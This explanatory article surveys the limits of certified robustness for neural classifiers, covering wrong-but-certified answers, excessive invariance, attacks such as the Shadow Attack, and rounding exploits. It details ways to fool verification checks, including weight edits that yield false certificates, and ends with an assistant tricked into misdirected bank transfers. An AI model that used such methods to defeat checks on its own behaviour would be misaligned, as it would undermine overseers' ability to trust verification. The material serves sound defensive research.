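Suppose a camera system labels a road sign "speed limit 50" and reports a certified radius of 36/255, or 0.141. Even if the proof is correct, an engineer who concludes that the system is secure also has to assume that the sign does say 50, that attackers cannot make larger changes or changes of another kind, that every image within the radius still shows a 50 sign, and that the running program behaves like the network in the proof.

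### A constant answer may be the wrong one

A certificate proves that an answer stays the same, but not that it is correct. Proving correctness would require the true label at the time of classification, and Brau and colleagues write that no current method comes close to supplying it.

Wrong answers often receive certificates even when nobody is attacking. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports that a Lipschitz certificate covered 46.12 per cent of test inputs for a CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.141. Only 35.95 per cent of test inputs were both certified and correctly labelled, so 22 per cent of the certificates were for wrong answers. That share was 24 per cent for a network that sorts particle-collision data into two classes, and under half a per cent for handwritten digits.

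By the same figures, the CIFAR-10 network was still right more often on the images it could certify (78 per cent) than on the rest (40 per cent), so an operator could reasonably send the uncertified images to a person to check. But this pattern comes from ordinary test images, and an attacker has no reason to preserve it.

### Attacks outside the threat model

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a change of only about two-thirds of a grey level per value when spread evenly over a whole CIFAR-10 image. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel replaces each value with its neighbour's. If neighbouring values typically differ by 10 levels, the shift has an ℓ2 length of about 2.2, 15 times the certified radius, yet a person would hardly notice the change. The certificate doesn't cover the shifted image, although the network may well label it correctly.

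Cullen and colleagues work out how much of one norm's threat model a certificate in another norm covers. For an image with d values, an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees safety against ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers a change of only 0.66 grey levels to every value. They also point to rotations, which norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover, and to attacks that do not alter the input, such as stealing the model or planting a backdoor during training.

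One response is to certify robustness to the changes that matter in practice. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) uses a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers into an image. Changing those numbers in particular directions adds weather effects, alters the picture's style or closes a person's eyes. The paper's method, GCERT, certifies that the classifier's answer stays constant along such directions. This suits a driving system better than a pixel norm does, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to real fog that looks different from the generator's.

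### When the correct answer changes inside the radius

A larger certified radius covers more attacks, but beyond a certain size it also covers images whose correct label differs from the original's. The certificate then proves that the network gets those images wrong, because it gives them the same label as the original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this excessive invariance, meaning that the network ignores a change that alters the correct answer.

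A digit classifier from 2019 has a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Most pixels in these images are nearly black or nearly white, so a network could reach such a radius by treating every pixel above 0.5 as white and the rest as black. A change of 0.4 would rarely alter that network's prediction, but a person can easily see a grey stroke of that strength.

Tramèr and colleagues built their examples by finding the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moving the original towards it by at most 0.4. They also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit for 37 per cent of the 100 automatically altered images and 88 per cent of the hand-edited ones.

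The certified network kept the original label on 96 per cent of the automatically altered images, roughly as its certificate guaranteed. Its labels matched the human labels on only 63 per cent of these images and 12 per cent of the hand-edited ones. On the images that people had relabelled, an undefended network matched the human labels more often than any of the robust networks tested. Adversarial training at larger ε increased the disagreement with human labels, and even small values had some effect.

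Tramèr and colleagues attribute the problem to features that predict the label in the dataset but not in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 among these digits, and remains so after changes of 0.4. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made the networks agree more often with the human labels, though those trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

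Certified radii for photographs are still too small for changes within them to commonly alter what the photograph shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19, while LipNeXt's ImageNet results were for radii of 36/255 and 1. But Tramèr and colleagues note that a change of small ℓ2 length can cover up a small object, so the safe radius differs from image to image.

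### Misclassified inputs with valid certificates

An attacker who can exceed the certified radius can also aim for a wrong answer that has its own certificate. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this in *Breaking certified defenses* with the Shadow Attack, which allows large changes but penalises those a person would notice, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels or a shift in the overall colour. The result looks like soft shading. Against randomised smoothing, the attack raises the probability of one wrong label across hundreds of noisy copies of the image, because a high probability gives a large certified radius.

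On CIFAR-10, the less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. With noise of σ = 0.5, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.65, against 0.47 for natural images. Their average radius was also larger at the other three noise levels. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as the general result, but their ImageNet figures are mixed. At σ = 0.25 the averages were almost equal, and at σ = 1 the attacked images averaged 0.64, against 1.04 for natural images. A small radius is therefore an unreliable sign of an attack.

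Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that these certificates remain technically correct. The linear classifier from the first section shows how this can happen. The input x = (3, 2) lies 2.4 from the boundary. Moving it 4.8 straight across the boundary gives (0.12, −1.84), which has the opposite label but is also 2.4 from the boundary, so its certificate is just as strong.

The certificate still limits the attacker in this example, because two certified regions with different labels can't overlap. If the original image has certified radius R, an attacker who wants a wrong answer with certified radius r has to move the image by at least R + r.

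A system can use certificates at the moment of classification by accepting an answer only if it is certified for all changes up to ε. If an attacker has altered the image by at most ε, the original lies within the certified region, so the network would have given it the same label. The system does not need to detect the attack for this to hold. The guarantee fails only if the attacker exceeds ε, but it does not correct mistakes the network would have made on the original image.

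If a system rejects uncertified answers, an attacker can try to make it refuse to answer, a weakness described in *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021). If an image has a certified radius of 0.2 and the system requires 0.141, an attacker must move the image by at least 0.2 to change its label, but a move of about 0.06 may reduce the radius below 0.141 and cause a refusal. Loose bounds can also cause refusals without an attack.

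Certificates can also help attackers find adversarial examples. In the linear example, an attacker who sees a certified radius of 2.4 knows that shorter steps cannot change the label. If a step of 3 crosses the boundary, the certificate on the far side has a radius of 0.6, so the attacker can move back by almost that much and keep the wrong label. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that an attack guided this way found the smallest adversarial examples 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10 per cent.

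Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That would hinder an outsider, but an attacker who has the weights can compute the certificates anyway. Certificates can help an attacker find smaller adversarial examples, but these still lie outside the certified radius, so the guarantee holds.

### Errors in the program that issues certificates

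A certifier's code can contain bugs even when the theorem behind it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) argue in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* that pen-and-paper proofs give less assurance than engineers expect of safety-critical software. They wrote a Lipschitz certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code.

Their work also exposed exploitable flaws in the reference program for GloRo, the training method that adds a "not certified" class. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the program certified 98.42 per cent of test digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

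Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, can cause such errors because it approaches the norm from below. For a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second, a starting vector with equal coordinates gives a first estimate of 2.15, although the norm is 3. A certificate that used 2.15 would give a radius 40 per cent too large. More iterations reduce the error, but any finite number can leave the estimate too low.

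Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts from the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the norm and is 3.04 for this matrix. Replacing W with WᵀW squares the norm, so the program can apply the same bound to WᵀW and take another square root. One such step gives 3.0006. If the program stops early, the certificate is slightly smaller than necessary but still valid.

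### Rounding in the deployed network

The proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers store numbers to a limited precision. The common float32 format keeps 24 binary digits, so near one million the gap between neighbouring numbers is 0.0625. If a program adds 1,000,000 to a score and later subtracts it, a score of 1.218 comes back as 1.1875 and a score of 1.219 as 1.25. Two scores on either side of the rounding point can be as close as we like and still end up 0.0625 apart, so no Lipschitz constant can bound the change.

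Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, so they might leave enough room for rounding errors. Murray tested this on the verified certifier, which does its own calculations exactly, and found false certificates for all three of its image classifiers, but only at radii of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. A search around ordinary test images found none at the standard radii.

He then gave the attacker control of the weights. He added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and changed the output biases to cancel it. In real arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and biases don't affect a Lipschitz constant. In float32 it increased the rounding errors about a millionfold. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found an image within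 that radius that the running network labelled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network. The true numbers may be higher, because the search was incomplete.

Murray repairs the certificate by subtracting the rounding errors from the margin. Let M be the lead that the running network computes for its chosen class over a rival at x, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of that lead in real arithmetic. Let E₁ bound the rounding error in the lead at x, and E₂ the error at any input within ε of x. The certificate requires, for every rival,

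M − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The real-arithmetic lead at x is at least M − E₁. Moving the input by up to ε lowers that lead by at most Lε, and rounding at the new input lowers the computed lead by at most a further E₂. If M = 1.2, Lε = 0.9 and each error bound is 0.1, a lead of at least 0.1 remains and the certificate is valid. If each error bound is 0.2, the program has to refuse to certify the input.

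The method computes E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. The error leaving a layer is at most roughly the layer's spectral norm times the error entering it, plus new rounding error proportional to the size of the numbers the layer handles. The program also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. If the designer can run the network in a more precise format before deployment, measurements from that run can tighten both bounds. The table shows the share of test inputs that each version certifies.

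| Network | Radius | Real arithmetic | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The repaired certifier rejected every known false certificate and took a few milliseconds per input. It loses little except on CIFAR-10, because the rounding bounds grow with the length of the input vector, while Lε grows with ε. A CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as its certified radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class network. The two networks have the same architecture, so network size does not explain the difference.

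On the CIFAR-10 network, ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, kept only 7.3 per cent of its real-arithmetic certified accuracy, even with settings that favoured it. Murray's method with measurements kept 76.6 per cent.

The repair certifies nothing in the less precise float16 format. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the program that ran the experiments is separate, unverified Python code. The method also assumes standard rounding rules, which some specialised hardware does not follow.

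Most other certificates have no such fix. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, which verified the pendulum controller, among the tools that assume real arithmetic throughout. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, the largest certified image classifier, because its designers used reduced precision to save computation. The practical risk at standard radii looks small for an ordinary trained network, but it is much larger when the weights come from someone the user does not trust.

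### Large certificates that protect little

Some verifiers certify a box instead of a ball, with a separate permitted range for each input value. They often look for the box with the largest volume, but volume can be a poor measure of protection because an attacker would target the input with the narrowest range. With two inputs, a box that allows changes of up to ±0.5 in the first and ±0.01 in the second has an area of 0.02. A square that allows ±0.07 in both has a slightly smaller area, but it allows seven times as much change in the second input.

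In *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?*, Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) propose instead to maximise the apothem, the distance from the centre of a shape to its side. They prove that an algorithm can find a box with the best apothem using a number of verifier calls that grows only linearly with the width of the input range. No algorithm that relies on such calls can find the box with the largest volume in reasonable time, even if each call took no time. In preliminary tests on images of digits and clothing, the shortest edge of their boxes was at least twice as long as in earlier work.

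They also compute "dual certifications", which give an upper limit on how large a certified box could be. This helps a user judge whether a small certificate reflects a fragile network or a weak method. The results still depend on the verifier used for each call. If that verifier does not account for rounding, a better-shaped box does not correct the error.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Certified networks usually label fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary ones do. The task itself can cause part of this loss. Suppose nine in ten images are cats at position 0 on a line, and the rest are dogs at position 0.1. A boundary between them gives perfect accuracy on unaltered images, but a change of 0.1 can move any image across it. Labelling every image a cat gives 90 per cent accuracy with or without an attack. No choice of network or proof method can avoid this trade-off, because the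 two classes are too close together.

If the classes are far enough apart, the Lipschitz limit costs nothing in principle. Suppose every cat image is at least 2r from every dog image. Define the score

F(x) = ½(distance from x to the nearest dog − distance from x to the nearest cat).

Changing x changes each distance by at most the length of the change, so F has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. F is at least r at every cat image and at most −r at every dog image. Its sign therefore classifies every image correctly, with a certified radius of r. But the formula requires all the images in advance, including those the system has not yet seen, and a trained network has to estimate the boundary from a sample.

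For CIFAR-10 at 36/255, much of the loss in clean accuracy has proved avoidable. Clean accuracy among the certified networks in the earlier comparison rose from 74.6 per cent in 2021 to 92.7 per cent in 2026, with better designs, larger networks and generated training images. At the much larger ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, accuracy under attack may have a real ceiling. Brau and colleagues cite a scaling study of adversarial training that reached 74 per cent accuracy under attack with 300 million generated images and predicted a plateau at around 90 per cent, which would take about a billion times as much computation to reach. Both figures are empirical, and the plateau is an extrapolation, so neither gives a firm limit for the task.

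A loose bound restricts the network more than necessary. If the computed Lipschitz bound is twice the true constant, training has to make the network half as sensitive as the target radius requires, which can prevent it from separating similar classes. The sandwich layers reduce this excess restriction.

Looseness also leaves robust inputs without certificates, and Murray's CIFAR-10 results show at most how many. At radius 0.141, attacks succeeded on at least 33.4 per cent of test images, and the real-arithmetic certificate covered 46.1 per cent. The remaining 20.5 per cent are undecided, so even a perfect proof method could certify no more than those for this network. The successful attacks reveal real weaknesses in the network, but the task doesn't necessarily make them unavoidable, since the network's clean accuracy was only 57.7 per cent.

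### Whether certification gives security

Cullen and colleagues draw on several of these gaps to argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, and that certificates may amount to "security theater" if users take the word "guarantee" at face value. Their central point is that a certificate can't show whether the input a system receives has already been attacked.

They also find too little evidence to help someone choose a method. Papers seldom compare the computing needs of different families of certificates, and the annual verification competition leaves out randomised smoothing and Lipschitz methods. A radius of 2 means little unless the reader knows how far apart the images in the dataset are. They want shared, audited code, following the example of OpenDP, an open-source project for privacy software.

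There seems to be no direct published reply, but Cullen and colleagues answer two objections themselves. The first is that a partial guarantee still improves security. They agree, but expect that false confidence could lead users to neglect other protections. The second is that these methods are still for specialists, who understand the limits. They respond that certificates will reach people who do not understand the limits, so researchers should explain them now.

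The concern about false confidence is plausible, but the paper supports it by comparison with studies of how people understand privacy guarantees, not with evidence of how users of certified models behave. It also overstates its case in saying that the only reliable, actionable information from a certification method is the absence of a certificate. Cullen and colleagues concede elsewhere that if an attacker stays within ε, a certificate at ε shows that the attack has not changed the answer. The absence of a certificate is less informative than they suggest, because it may only mean that the bound was loose. Their narrower conclusion, that a certificate is a guarantee about one threat model and a security plan has to deal with the rest, is better supported.

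### What a specification for text would need

A very small pixel change leaves an image's meaning intact, but text has no equally convenient measure of change. The Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extension of this distance. The method can then certify, with one forward pass, that the classifier's answer will not change under a certain number of edits.

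A certificate's guarantee is precise, but it may not be the one a user wants, because the same radius can be too large for one change and too small for another. Changing one letter turns "The loan is now approved" into "The loan is not approved". A classifier that reads bank letters should change its answer, but a certificate for one edit would prove that it doesn't. "We have approved your loan" keeps the original meaning but is many edits away, so that certificate would not cover it.

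A distance measure that perfectly reflected differences in meaning would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. Under such a measure, any text would be closer to every text with the same correct label than to any text with a different one. With one labelled example per class, we could then classify any text by finding the nearest example, without using the network.

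A more practical specification lists the operations an attacker can perform that leave the correct answer unchanged. The PDF attack in the first section was specified this way: the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. For a spam filter, the list might include replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. If 50 letters in a message each have one look-alike, the message has 2⁵⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁵. A filter that first converts every look-alike to the standard letter gives all these versions the same answer, which can be proved without using a norm. The proof does not cover a spammer who rewrites the message.

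A specification that requires constant output doesn't suit systems that write text, because two good replies to the same question may share few words. A designer could instead specify what must never happen, for example that an assistant with access to a bank account never transfers more than £100 without approval, whatever text it receives. A separate program can enforce that limit on every transfer, and engineers can verify that program without proving anything about the language model. The limit does not stop someone from tricking the assistant into sending £90 to the wrong person.
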